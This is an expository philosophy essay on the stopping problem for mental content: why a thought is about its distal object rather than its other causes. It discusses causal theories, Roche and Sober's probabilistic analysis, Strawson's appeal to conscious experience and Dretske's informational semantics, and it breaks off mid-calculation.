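# The stopping problem for mental content: why a representation is about an object and not about the other causes in the chain

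## Why having a cause does not settle what a thought is about

The stopping problem in the philosophy of mind is how to explain what gives a thought or a perception its object. Suppose someone looks over a gate and thinks "there's a cow". The thought is about the cow, which is one of its causes. Its other causes include light bouncing off the cow, an image on the retina, a burst of activity in the optic nerve and, further back, the cow's parents, but the thought is not about any of those. If thoughts get their objects from their causes, something has to single out one link in the chain as the object, and causation by itself does not seem to do it. Galen Strawson named the problem in *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005) and regards it as routine for any theory with a causal component. In the case of perception, philosophers also call it the distality problem or the horizontal problem.

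The technical word for aboutness is intentionality, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the term derives from a Latin word meaning "directed at", and beliefs, desires, memories and perceptions all have intentionality. A representation is an internal state or a public sign that is about something and can represent it accurately or inaccurately. Its content is what it means or is about. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes mental representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside the system. In the example, the representation is presumably a pattern of brain activity, and its content is that there is a cow over there.

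The person at the gate could also be wrong. Walking home at night, she might see a cow and think "there's a horse". Her thought has the content that there is a horse, so it misrepresents what is in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* has a similar case, in which someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Many philosophers regard this capacity for error as essential to representation. Smoke can be a sign of fire, but it cannot misrepresent fire, because if there is no fire, the smoke was never a sign of one.

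### The cow's causal chain

One reason to look to causes is that resemblance cannot always determine what a representation is about. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the modern discussion, drew attention to this problem for the older idea that a thought is about whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. It is natural to hope that thoughts work in a similar way, so that the thought at the gate is about a cow because a cow caused it.

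The difficulty appears as soon as one writes out the chain.

| Link | Place in the chain |
|---|---|
| The ancestors of the species and, in principle, everything back to the Big Bang | Remote cause |
| The cow's parents | Remote cause |
| The cow in the field | Distal object |
| Light travelling from the cow to the eye | Proximal cause |
| A cow-shaped image on the retina | Proximal cause |
| Signals in the optic nerve and in the thalamus, a relay station in the brain | Proximal cause |
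| Activity in the primary visual cortex | Proximal cause |
| The brain state that is the thought "there's a cow" | The representation |

A proximal cause lies between the distal object and the representation in the causal chain, and a remote cause lies further back than the distal object. The phrase "distal object" labels the point where people ordinarily take the chain to stop, but does not explain why it stops there.

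The simplest causal theory of content faces this problem. Garson states the theory in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, using Jerry Fodor's 1987 name for it, the crude causal theory. It holds that the content of a type of representation is whatever reliably causes representations of that type. Cows reliably cause the brain state in the example, so on this theory the brain state means that there is a cow. The word "reliably" excludes flukes, such as a blow to the head that once happens to bring cows to mind.

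A theory on which a thought is about whatever reliably causes it does not exclude the other causes in the chain. Whenever a cow causes the thought through sight, it does so by producing a cow-shaped image on the retina, and images of that shape reliably cause the thought. So do the signals they produce in the optic nerve. Earlier in the chain, every cow has parents, so whenever a cow helps to cause the thought, its parents have helped too. Most cows' parents never cause a thought in this person, but neither do most cows, so this does not rule the parents out. Under the theory, each link qualifies as the content as well as the cow does.

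One might try to rank the links and choose the one with the strongest connection to the thought. This makes things worse. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a cow in view produces a cow-shaped retinal image 80 times in 100, that such an image produces the thought 95 times in 100, and that any other image produces it once in 100. The probability of the thought given the cow is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.762,

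which is well below the 0.95 that goes with the image. The exact figures do not matter. The cow affects the thought only through the image, so the probability of the thought given the cow is an average of two probabilities, one for when the image occurs and one for when it does not, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove the general result for chains in which each link raises the probability of the later ones and "screens off" the earlier ones. Screening off means that, once one knows whether the later link occurred, the earlier link makes no further difference to the probability of the effect. On a theory that chose the strongest connection, thoughts about cows would turn out to be thoughts about retinas, or about whatever happens in the brain just before the thought.

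Garson points out that nobody accepts the crude theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* reports wide agreement that causal and informational relations are not enough for content, since tree trunks, smoke and thermostats carry information about their causes without representing them in the relevant sense. The crude theory is still worth studying because more careful theories also start from these relations and face the same difficulty.

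### Two unattractive ways out

The truth of a thought depends on what it is about. If a defender of the theory accepts that the links in the causal chain qualify equally, and that there is no fact about which of them the thought is about, then there may be no fact about whether the thought is true. If the person at the gate sees a cardboard cow and thinks there is a cow in the field, her thought is true if it is about the cow-shaped image on her retina and false if it is about a cow. She is plainly mistaken, but on this view nothing settles whether she is. The view also undermines ordinary explanations of behavior. She keeps the gate shut because she thinks there is a cow in the field, and an explanation that left open whether she was thinking about her own retina would not tell us why she does so.

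The alternative is that the thought is about all the links at once. Its content would be "there is a cow, or a cow-shaped retinal image, or a certain pattern in the optic nerve", and so on. An "or" statement is true when any of its parts is true, so the cardboard cow would make this thought true. The thought could hardly ever be false, because some activity in the optic nerve nearly always precedes it. Joining the links with "and" would make it possible for the thought to be false again, but then everyone who has ever seen a cow would have had a thought about the optic nerve, including people who have never heard of one. Fodor also objected to long "or" contents. Psychology needs generalisations that apply to mental states because of what they mean, and laws of nature do not usually cover open-ended lists of unrelated things.

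### Four problems that are easy to confuse

The stopping problem is one of several ways in which a causal theory can leave a thought's content unsettled, and the literature does not always distinguish them. They differ in where the rival candidates for that content are. The candidates may be at different points along a single causal chain, on separate chains that end in the same kind of thought, or in the same place at the same time.

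Depth gives rise to the stopping problem: the cow, its parents and the retinal image all lie on one path to one thought.

Different kinds of things can cause the same thought, which creates the disjunction problem, named after a 1984 paper by Fodor. Horses cause the thought "there's a horse", but cows at night sometimes do too. The problem is to explain why the thought means "horse", which makes it false when a cow causes it, rather than "horse or cow at night", which would make it true whichever animal caused it.

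In 1960, W. V. O. Quine raised a problem that arises when things are superimposed. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs that are still joined together. No experiment could present someone with the rabbit without also presenting the parts. Any causal relation between rabbits and a thought therefore also holds between undetached rabbit parts and the thought, so causes alone cannot show that the thought is about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts.

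The vertical problem is to determine which property a state attributes to an object when philosophers agree on the object. Garson notes that philosophers who agree that a toad's state is about the worm it detects still disagree over whether the state represents a worm, something edible, or a small, long object moving along its longest axis. This problem is closely related to Quine's, since both concern several properties of one thing. But a worm can be inedible if it is poisonous, whereas a rabbit is never present without its parts.

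The border between the stopping problem and the vertical problem is disputed. The philosopher Peter Schulte imagined an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that hunt the red insects because they need potassium in their diet. Schulte treats the question of whether the toad's state is about the redness or the potassium as a "far-out" version of the distality problem, because the potassium is further back in the chain than the colour. Garson replies that it is not a distality problem, because both sides agree that the state is about the insect and differ only over the property. That seems right for the insect, because redness and potassium belong to the same animal. But a cow's parents are different animals from the cow, so whether a thought is about the cow or its mother is not a question about which property of the cow the thought represents. Remote causes of that sort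 therefore still belong to the stopping problem.

Some authors treat the stopping problem as part of the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories lists together several things that might cause a representation of a dog without being what it means: foxes in poor light, a dose of LSD, the question of what kind of animal "Fido" is, and the links on the pathway from the dog to the brain. They can be grouped because one can always write the rival content with an "or" ("dog or retinal projection of a dog"). But a fox causes the thought in place of a dog, while a retinal image causes it along with the dog every time someone sees a dog correctly. A condition that rules out foxes may therefore not rule out retinal images. Suppose that only causes operating in normal conditions count, with good light, a short distance and no drugs. That rules out the fox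 and the LSD but not the retinal image, because a dog in perfect light produces one too.

Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem, in which the rival contents concern the same moment, from the distality problem, in which they concern earlier and later moments. They then examine eight definitions of content that use only probability and causal order, along with 240 combinations of them. One definition identifies the content with whatever is most probable given the thought. It can handle the distality problem, but it cannot rule out "dog or fox", which is never less probable than "dog". Another identifies the content with whatever makes the thought most probable. It can handle the disjunction problem but fails on distality, for the reason the invented figures illustrated. None of the definitions or combinations can handle both problems, although Roche and Sober see some promise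 in a further modification. This is good evidence that the two problems are distinct, whatever one thinks of purely probabilistic theories.

### What a good answer must do

An answer to the stopping problem must exclude both the proximal and the remote causes, allow for misrepresentation, and do all this without assuming the aboutness it is meant to explain.

A theory that excludes proximal causes can still allow thoughts about retinas, such as those eye surgeons have every day. Roche and Sober observe that a theory may allow some beliefs about retinal states, but goes too far if it implies that no belief is ever about events in the external world. Martínez says it is widely agreed that a theory of representation must allow for distal content. His example is V4, an area of the visual cortex. Many neuroscientists hold that some activity there represents the colour of things outside the head.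 A theory on which it represented activity in V1, another visual area, would fail this requirement.

A theory of content must also rule out causes more remote than the object. These get less attention, perhaps because nobody thinks that a glimpse of a cow is about the cow's grandmother. A rule like "go back to the earliest cause that the state carries information about" correctly passes over the retina but gives no reason to stop at the cow. Under Roche and Sober's test, a theory passes only if it can reject the earlier cause as well as the later one.

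A theory of content must explain how thoughts can be false and why they are not about their proximal causes, and these two requirements are connected. If "there's a cow" meant that a certain image was on the retina, cardboard cows and cows on film would make it true by producing that image, and only a fault inside the nervous system could make it false. People make mistakes about cows much more often than such faults occur, and those mistakes are about cows, not retinal images.

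An explanation of what a thought is about can easily be circular without anyone noticing. Saying that a thought is about a cow because the person is trying to identify the cow is circular, since trying to identify something is already a state directed at that thing. Similarly, Paul Grice explained what speakers mean in terms of the effects they intend to have on an audience, which may be a good account of speech but leaves the content of the intentions unexplained. Words and road signs can get their meaning from the people who use them, but thoughts at the most basic level can't get theirs this way. The appeal to normal conditions has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which conditions are normal. Martínez argues that if cognitive scientists decide, the result is in a sense only a theory of what the state represents for cognitive scientists.

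A theory that meets this last demand can still draw on many nonsemantic facts. Teleosemantics, for instance, appeals to the biological function of the system that produces or uses a representation. Such functions don't depend on anyone's thoughts, since hearts had the function of pumping blood before anyone thought about hearts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, no approach is generally agreed to separate the right causes from the wrong ones without using semantic notions, and the recurring worry is that these approaches still rely on them.

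## Lucy's moose and Strawson's argument

Strawson argues that no theory can meet these demands if it leaves out conscious experience. In his example, two people, Lucy and Louis, are having exactly the same experience, one that someone might have when thinking about or picturing a particular real moose called Mandy. Lucy's experience has normal causal links to Mandy, whom she has seen in person or in pictures, or read about. Louis has never had any contact with a moose. A freak brainstorm produced his experience and the dispositions that go with it, such as a readiness to say certain things about moose if asked.

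Lucy is thinking about Mandy, while Louis only believes he is thinking about a real animal. Their experiences feel exactly alike, and Strawson stipulates that they also have the same dispositions, so the difference must lie in what caused the experiences. Strawson sees no mystery in this, since a photograph also gets its subject from its causes.

Strawson therefore still holds that to think about a particular real object such as Mandy, a person must have a suitable causal connection to it. He denies only that this connection is enough. Lucy's thought also has causes in her brain, her optic nerve and the light by which she once saw Mandy, but she isn't thinking about any of these. If she knows Mandy only from a photograph, she isn't thinking about the photograph either, though it is also a cause. Strawson regards it as an objective fact that she is thinking about Mandy alone, and he suggests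 that anyone who doubts this should try thinking of an absent friend.

### Two kinds of excess

Strawson uses "intentionality" more narrowly than most philosophers do. He doesn't apply it to words and road signs, which get their aboutness from people. He asks whether something without experience, such as a puddle or a thermometer, could be about anything in its own right. He argues that if it could, there would be far too much aboutness in the world.

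1. The world divides into causes and effects in ways that don't depend on human opinion, and effects can be reliable signs of their causes.
2. In that sense, every effect carries information about its cause.
3. Suppose that carrying information is enough to make something about its cause, even where there is no experience. Then nearly everything is about something. The flight of a football is about the kick that sent it.
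4. Information also passes along causal chains. Suppose that only D could have brought about E, so that E carries the information that D happened. If the same goes for D and C, for C and B, and for B and A, then E also carries the information that A happened.
5. So anything that is about its cause in this way is also about the causes of its cause, and so on back, perhaps without end.
6. Lucy's thought is about Mandy and no other link in the chain. Something more than information must therefore make it about her.

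The argument contains two complaints. The first is that almost everything would be about something, and the second is that each of these things would be about far too many objects. Only the second is the stopping problem.

The claim that aboutness would be everywhere is easier to resist, because a puddle seems able to represent the moon by reflecting it, whereas a football in flight seems to represent nothing. Strawson replies that the puddle seems special only because reflections remind people of their own seeing. An image of the moon appears only to an observer in the right position, and from infinitely many other positions no such image appears. Traffic noise also affects the puddle, and a suitable observer could read that effect as a sign of the traffic.

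A more promising restriction is to count only states that can misrepresent, but Strawson doubts that this excludes much. A particle might normally enter a certain state only when it meets a particle of another kind, and then one day enter that state without having met one. On one view, he says, that is already misrepresentation. This conclusion seems hasty, because an error requires failing to meet a standard, and what usually happens is not obviously a standard. Most of his opponents would look to biological functions for the standard, but Strawson rejects that source too. Those opponents agree with him that information alone is not enough for content, so they needn't accept that footballs represent kicks.

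Restricting aboutness to human brains wouldn't answer the other complaint, because a theory would still have to explain why the state in Lucy's brain is about Mandy and not about the light.

One might question whether information really travels so far. Step 4 assumes that each effect could have had only one cause, so that the effect makes the cause certain. Suppose instead that each link makes the one before it 95% probable, and that later links add nothing once one knows about the link in between. With four links between E and A, the probability of A given E could be as low as

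0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

and with twenty links it could be as low as 0.36. This helps to exclude Mandy's distant ancestors. But the decline is gradual, with no sudden drop just beyond Mandy, and the links that do best are the ones nearest the thought. Relaxing the assumption therefore weakens the claim that each state would have infinitely many objects without solving the stopping problem.

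### How experience might stop the chain

By "conscious experience", philosophers often mean sensations, images and moods. Strawson thinks that there is also cognitive experience, which is what it is like to think or understand something. An English speaker who hears "I'm reading *War and Peace*" hears a series of sounds, as they would if they heard a string of nonsense words, but they also understand the sentence. According to Strawson, that understanding is part of the experience. Critics say that hearing the sentence differs from hearing nonsense only in the mental images, emotions or other familiar kinds of experience involved. Both sides rely on introspection, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

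Strawson's solution depends on there being cognitive experience. Lucy's experience includes her taking it to be an experience of a particular thing, Mandy. This taking is part of what the experience is like, not a second thought in which she reflects on the experience and decides what it is about. Her causal history supplies the candidates for what she is thinking about, and the taking settles which one it is. She takes her experience to be about Mandy, not about light or a nerve, so the chain stops at Mandy.

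The same idea is meant to explain error. If someone connected Lucy to a perfect simulator without telling her, she would be wrong about what her experiences were of, because she would still take them to be of real things around her. Strawson thinks a robot without experience would get nothing wrong in that situation, because it never took its states to be about anything.

Several of his examples show how causes and takings combine.

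| Case | Causes | What the person takes the experience to be of | What it is about, according to Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy thinks of Mandy | Mandy, through sight, pictures or reading | Mandy | Mandy |
| Louis has an identical experience | A brainstorm, with no past contact with moose | A particular moose | No concrete object |
| A brainstorm makes Lucy think of Mandy | A brainstorm, with past contact with Mandy | Mandy | Mandy |
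| Lucy sees a rock in the mist | The rock | Mandy, and a physical object over there | The rock |
| Louis stares at a scene in a daze | The scene | Nothing; he sees only an array of colours | Nothing |

A brainstorm triggers the thought in two of these cases, yet Lucy's thought is about Mandy and Louis's isn't. The relevant causal connection must therefore be the one that gave Lucy her idea of Mandy, not the one that triggered this particular thought. Strawson requires only that the connection be "suitable" and doesn't say which connections are, so he may be leaving part of what determines the object unexplained.

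The case is harder when Lucy sees a rock in the mist and takes it to be Mandy, who may be miles away. She is clearly making a mistake about the rock, which she couldn't be if taking it to be Mandy made her experience about Mandy. Strawson accepts that taking the thing to be a moose can't stop the chain at the rock. But he points out that Lucy also takes it to be a physical object over there in the mist. This does stop the chain at the rock, because the rock is over there and her retina and neurons are not. He adds that the same applies if the thing is only a dark curl in the mist.

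Location can't always settle what an experience is about. Suppose that Lucy is looking into a large mirror without realising it, and sees a moose that is standing behind her. She takes the moose to be straight ahead, where there is only a wall. It would be natural to say that she sees the moose but is wrong about where it is. In the mist, by contrast, she is right about the place and wrong about the animal. If different parts of the taking point to different things, Strawson needs a rule about which part counts. Otherwise we have to decide first what the experience is about, and then choose whichever part of the taking fits our decision.

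### Does the taking already have an object?

Taking an experience to be of Mandy seems to be a state that is already about Mandy. If it is, the explanation is circular, and we can still ask why the taking is about Mandy and not about light. Strawson considers a version of this objection, in which an imagined critic complains that he has explained intentionality in terms of "intent" and left it there. He replies that many philosophers now discuss intentionality as if it had nothing to do with experience, so it is informative to tie it to something only conscious beings have, even if the explanation is circular. This reply addresses whether intentionality requires experience, but it doesn't explain how the intent comes to have one object and not another.

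Other parts of Strawson's paper support a better reply. Lucy and Louis share the taking, and Louis isn't thinking about Mandy, so the taking by itself can't be about Mandy. It is a quality of the experience, and it gives Lucy's thought an object only together with her history. This reply avoids the circle but leaves unclear how such a quality could select anything.

Strawson makes this harder by denying that the experiential character of a thought is true or false in itself. Suppose someone thinks about the average distance from the moon to the earth. A perfect duplicate of her, who sprang into existence a moment ago by chance, would have the same experience. So would a brain in a vat, if its artificial inputs were right. Strawson says the experiential character they all share is no more true or false by itself than a bare sensation is. Yet if Lucy takes something to be a moose, she seems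 to be right if it is a moose and wrong if it is a rock. If the character of her experience sets no such condition, it is hard to see how Mandy could fit it better than a burst of activity in the optic nerve does.

One possible answer is that the character sets a condition only in combination with a causal history. The word "here" works a little like this, since it doesn't refer to any place until someone uses it somewhere. The character of Lucy's experience might pick out Mandy when combined with her history, and nothing when combined with Louis's. This fits Strawson's claim that experience can't fix the object without a causal context. But "here" refers to the speaker's location because English speakers use it according to a rule, and nobody laid down a rule for getting from experiences and histories to objects. We still need an explanation of why Lucy's experience and history together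 pick out Mandy rather than the light.

A description could provide the rule. Lucy would have some conception of what she is thinking about, such as a moose with a pale patch on its shoulder, and her thought would be about whichever of its causes fits that conception. This excludes the light and the neurons, because they are not moose, but it doesn't obviously exclude Mandy's mother. She is also a moose, she might have had a similar patch, and she is a remote cause of the thought, since Mandy would not exist without her.

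Lucy's experience can't determine by itself which individual she is thinking about, even if she takes it to be of one particular moose rather than any moose that fits. If she had met a different animal that looked and behaved exactly like Mandy, her experience could have been just the same, but her thought would have been about that animal. Her causal history has to determine which individual it is, and that history includes both Mandy and the mother.

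Lucy might think of Mandy as "the moose I saw by the lake", which excludes the mother if she was never there. But this description picks out Mandy only if Lucy saw Mandy rather than the light Mandy reflected, and explaining why that is what she saw is the stopping problem for perception. The description theory therefore works best when another theory already explains what the person perceived.

### Is the power primitive?

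Strawson offers no such rule. When his critic asks how the quality of an experience could make its object determinate, he answers that "it just can". The critic calls this magic, as if adding experience made intentionality appear with a "pff!", and Strawson accepts the "pff!" thesis. He compares it to suddenly seeing what a picture shows after it has looked like a mess of shapes. He also says that a God who knew the character of Lucy's experience and its causes would know what she was thinking about. That is true if there is such a fact, but it doesn't explain what makes it a fact.

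Strawson admits that his answer may be unsatisfying because it ends in something that cannot be analysed further. He doesn't see this as an objection, because he thinks cognitive experience is one of the kinds of experience that exist, like vision and hearing. But the existence of vision doesn't explain why a visual experience is about a cow and not a retinal image. Someone who accepts that cognitive experience exists can similarly ask what makes it about one cause rather than the others.

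Every theory has to take something as basic. Physicists can treat electric charge that way because laws about charge predict a great deal. Strawson offers no comparable laws about takings, so his theory can't identify the object in a new case, such as the one with the mirror, without relying on what we already think the object is.

Strawson once gave the problem less importance. In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, a draft from about 2002, he tells the same story about two people who seem to be thinking of a statue on Easter Island. He holds that thinking about a real object consists of having an experience with the right character, having whatever non-experiential properties are needed, and standing in the right causal relation to the object. On this view, thoughts about numbers don't require the causal relation. He mentions the question of where to stop in the causal chain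 only in a note, as a routine complication that creates no special difficulty for his view.

In the draft, Strawson is also more doubtful about what experience contributes. He imagines a creature that looks after horses very competently and has colour experiences that play no part in its behaviour. The creature is conscious, but that plainly doesn't give it genuine thoughts about horses. Strawson then considers what further experience it would need, and writes that he isn't sure there is much one can say.

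In the abstract of *Real intentionality* (2004), Strawson already complains that aboutness would be everywhere and that each state would have too much of it. In the 2005 version, he calls the difficulty the stopping problem and says it is exactly what justifies his insistence on experience. Philosophers sometimes credit the name to a further version from 2008.

The change raises a problem about babies. In the draft, a baby who hears a sound is aware of it even if the baby has no sense that the experience is of anything. By 2005, Strawson says that someone who stares at a scene in a daze, without taking the experience to be of anything, has no intentionality. If a newborn is like the person in the daze, its experience of hearing a rattle isn't yet about the rattle. If the experience is about the rattle, something other than how the baby takes it must explain why it is about the rattle and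 not another cause in the chain. The later paper leaves open when intentionality begins in children, though Strawson says that cats have it.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Most of a person's beliefs are not conscious at any given moment. Someone fast asleep still believes that grass is green. Strawson accepts that this is true to say, but he denies that the sleeper is in any state that is about grass. The belief is a disposition, for example to answer "yes" when asked whether grass is green. He thinks a disposition can't have content in the required sense, just as a fragile glass is disposed to break without any breaking going on inside it.

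In the draft, Strawson supports this by imagining thirty seconds of dreamless sleep for Louis, who wrongly believes that Mount Fuji is in Australia. Louis's brain is full of electrical and chemical activity, and some arrangement of neurons makes it true that he has this belief. But Strawson argues that someone who could observe all of this activity would find nothing in it that was intrinsically about a mountain. He compares the sleeping brain to a CD, which contains no music until someone plays it.

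An obvious objection is that people act on beliefs without consciously thinking about them. The person at the gate may shut it out of habit while thinking about her dinner, but she still shuts it because she believes there are cows in the field. Jerry Fodor made a similar point in an email to Strawson quoted in the draft. He doubted that his thoughts were usually conscious, and said that his thought that it was raining was the same thought whether or not he was aware of it. Strawson replies that if unconscious states can have content because of their role in causing behaviour, there is no good reason to deny content to the states of a pocket calculator.

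A defender of teleosemantics would say there is such a reason, since calculators have no biological functions of their own. Even if Strawson is right about calculators, his reply leaves the explanation of the gate incomplete. On his view, her belief has no object while she isn't thinking about cows, so its being about cows can't explain what she does.

On a milder view, unconscious beliefs get their objects from conscious thoughts. The philosopher John Searle treats an unconscious belief as a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts, which give the belief its content. If the person at the gate would think about cows when asked why she shut it, her belief is about cows. This would extend Strawson's solution to unconscious beliefs without requiring a separate solution for each one. It also fits Strawson's own examples, because he identifies a sleeper's disposition by the thought that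 would express it.

Borrowing is less plausible for the visual system, because much of its processing never itself becomes conscious. Searle says that unconscious states that are not available to the person at all have no intentionality. If he is right, a neuroscientist who says that some early visual activity represents an edge rather than a pattern of light is describing a useful way to think about the brain, and the stopping problem does not arise for that activity. If the neuroscientist is stating a fact, though, something other than conscious experience can select a distal object.

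### Other defenders of consciousness

Strawson's theory is a form of phenomenal intentionality, the view that genuine aboutness comes from conscious experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), philosophers increasingly see this view as one of the main approaches to intentionality. In the strong version, experience constitutes every case of intentionality. The moderate version, which most defenders accept, allows other cases as long as they derive at least partly from experience. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended the strong version, and Pitt and Mendelovici agree with Strawson that beliefs have no intentionality while nobody is thinking about them.

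Strawson doesn't fit neatly into either group. He thinks only conscious states have intentionality, which sounds like the strong version. But Lucy and Louis have the same experiences, so if intentionality depended only on experience, they would be thinking about the same thing. Without the causal condition, which he keeps, Strawson couldn't say that they aren't.

Horgan and Tienson argue that experience has a kind of directedness that doesn't depend on a connection with the person's actual surroundings. In this sense Lucy and Louis have the same intentionality. They conclude that causal theories are deeply mistaken if they are meant to cover all intentionality. Strawson describes something similar in his draft when he says that both experiences purport to be about a statue, so the disagreement is partly about words. However, if directedness doesn't depend on the actual world, we still need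 an account of what connects Lucy's experience to Mandy. A causal account would again have to explain why the connection is to Mandy and not to some other link in the causal chain.

Their work does suggest how sensory experience might help. When someone looks at a red pen on a table, the red appears as a property of the pen, and the pen appears at a particular place in the room. Nothing in the experience looks like activity in the optic nerve. This gives some support to Strawson's treatment of the rock in the mist, and it doesn't depend on the disputed idea of cognitive experience. Brian Loar and Adam Pautz, for instance, effectively restrict phenomenal intentionality to perception and other sensory states.

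Other philosophers have appealed to experience to solve related problems. Searle responded to Quine's rabbit example by arguing that people can tell from the first-person point of view that they mean rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. Pitt, Terence Horgan and George Graham have argued that experience can solve the disjunction problem. These arguments share the idea that a concept is of whatever the person takes it to be of. This idea is easier to apply when the candidates are different ways of thinking about something, because thinking of a rabbit may well feel different from thinking of rabbit parts. In Lucy's case, the stopping problem includes a choice between two animals, Mandy and her mother, and Lucy might think of both in exactly the same way.

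Michelle Montague proposes a more definite condition, that an experience is a perception of an object only if it represents enough of the object's properties correctly. A visual experience of an elephant does not correctly represent enough properties of the retina or the photons to be a perception of either. Her condition gives a reason to exclude those causes, whereas Strawson's appeal to a primitive power gives none. But it excludes some cases that many people would accept as perception. A photograph can be of an elephant even if it is so blurred that it shows almost nothing, and one might say the same of a very poor perception. The condition also fails to exclude remote causes that look like the object, unless the properties that count include location.

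Strawson claims that only experience could determine which of its causes a representation is about. Gareth Evans and Fred Dretske suggested an alternative for perception, in which a perceiver must be in a state that enables her to locate or keep track of the object. Dretske didn't require this state to be conscious. Seeing an elephant helps someone find the elephant, but not its ancestors, the light on its way to her eye or her own retina. The proposal explains less about Lucy's case, because she can think of Mandy without having any idea where Mandy is.

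Whether any experience-based answer succeeds also depends on what consciousness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that phenomenal intentionality is strictly compatible with causal theories, because consciousness might itself consist of causal or informational relations to the environment. If it did, the character of Lucy's experience would depend on what her brain states were causally related to, and the stopping problem would return, because the theory of consciousness would have to explain why the relevant relation was to moose and not to retinal images. Strawson avoids this because he thinks that the character of an experience doesn't depend on its causes, which is why Louis's experience can have the same character as Lucy's. But that independence also makes it hard to see how the character could make her experience about Mandy in particular.

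## The doorbell, the rattlesnake and Dretske's use of information

Fred Dretske tried to explain what makes a state about something without appealing to experience. He accepted the premise that Strawson uses against such theories, that information travels along causal chains. In one of his examples, someone presses a doorbell button. This closes a circuit and rings the bell, which makes a membrane vibrate in the listener's ear. The listener's experience carries information about the button, the bell and the membrane, but what she hears is the bell.

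*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and would be lower without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The full definition also allows for what the receiver already knows.

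Dretske requires certainty partly because people get knowledge from information. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking doesn't know that it is red, so a probability of 0.94 isn't enough. He also wants information to pass along a chain without loss, as it does in Strawson's argument. He calls this the xerox principle, by analogy with a photocopy of a photocopy that still shows the original page. The principle would fail with any lower threshold, because uncertainty builds up from link to link. To make certainty possible, Dretske treats some conditions as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could turn to putty, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what the needle shows, and he thinks we should treat the senses the same way.

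By the xerox principle, a sound that carries the information that the bell is ringing also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske accepts this, since he thinks a signal normally carries many pieces of information, one nested inside another. So he needs something besides information to explain why the listener hears the bell rather than the button.

### Why the listener doesn't hear the button

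In his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske says that the experience of hearing a doorbell gives the bell a primary representation and the button only a secondary one. The bell's representation is primary relative to the button's because the experience's information about the button depends on the link between the button and the bell, while its information about the bell does not. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes the relevant passages.

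One can test for this by imagining the link broken. Suppose a short circuit makes the bell ring from time to time with nobody at the door. The sound still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but no longer any about the button. Suppose instead that the button is rusty and squeaks loudly when pressed. The listener might notice the squeak even with the bell disconnected, so her experience would give the button a primary representation too. Dretske points out that this is exactly when people would say she can hear the button.

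The test is good at excluding remote causes. Seeing a cow gives someone information about its parents only because cows have parents. If laboratories could grow cows from scratch, seeing one would still give information about the cow, but none about any parents. The test also excludes Mandy's mother, who was hard for Strawson to exclude because she might look just like Mandy. However alike the two animals are, Lucy gets information about the mother only through the mother's link to Mandy.

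Dretske acknowledges that the same test gives the wrong answer for causes closer to the experience than the bell. Suppose a device sets the membrane in the ear vibrating while the bell is silent. The experience still carries information about the membrane but no longer about the bell, so the bell has only a secondary representation relative to the membrane. The reasoning that favours the bell over the button also favours the membrane over the bell, and the auditory nerve over the membrane. Applied repeatedly, it would make the experience about whatever happens just before it.

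Dretske made two suggestions about this in 1981. One relies on constancy mechanisms, the perceptual processes that give the same output for the same external property even when the sensory input varies. The other is that beliefs are "mute" about how they arose. Someone who believes that Elmer has died may have read it in a newspaper, heard it from a friend or watched him die, and nothing in the belief shows which. By contrast, a voltage can move a voltmeter's needle only through a current, a magnetic field and a turning force on the coil, so the needle's position carries information about all of these. According to Dretske, this is why voltmeters don't believe anything. In both suggestions, many different proximal causes lead to the same state, an idea his later answer develops.

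### Which end the numbers favour

Dretske's theory of perception already gives losing detail an important role. In *Sensation and Perception* (1981), he describes a car whose speedometer can show any of 100 equally likely speeds. The speedometer feeds a device that sounds one of four tones to tell a new driver which gear to use. One bit is the amount of information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The speedometer carries about 6.65 bits about the car's speed. The third tone, which sounds from 25 to 49 miles per hour, carries only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. Dretske argues that recognition requires this kind of loss, since a system that passed on every detail would never treat two different things as the same.

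But this loss of detail doesn't make the tone about the car rather than the speedometer. The third tone leaves open whether the pointer is at 32 or 43, but it still carries the information that the pointer is between 25 and 49. A less detailed description of the proximal cause, here the pointer's approximate position, is therefore as good a candidate for the tone's content as the car's speed is.

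A small invented example shows how much can change when several channels meet. Let C be whether the bell is ringing, which is as likely as not. A sensory signal Q matches C 90% of the time, and a brain state R matches Q 90% of the time. Each link is equally likely to fail in either direction, and the errors are independent. If two things that are each on half the time disagree with probability e, with both kinds of disagreement equally common, the information they share is

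1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) measures the uncertainty that is left about one of them once the other is known. R and Q disagree with probability 0.1, and H(0.1) is about 0.47, so they share about 0.53 bits. R matches C if both links work or both fail, which has a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

R and C therefore disagree with probability 0.18. H(0.18) is about 0.68, which leaves 0.32 bits. The proximal cause wins easily.

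Now suppose that there are three cues, such as a sound, a flashing light and a vibration in the floor. Each matches C 90% of the time, again with independent errors, and R goes with the majority. R is then right about the bell when at least two cues are right:

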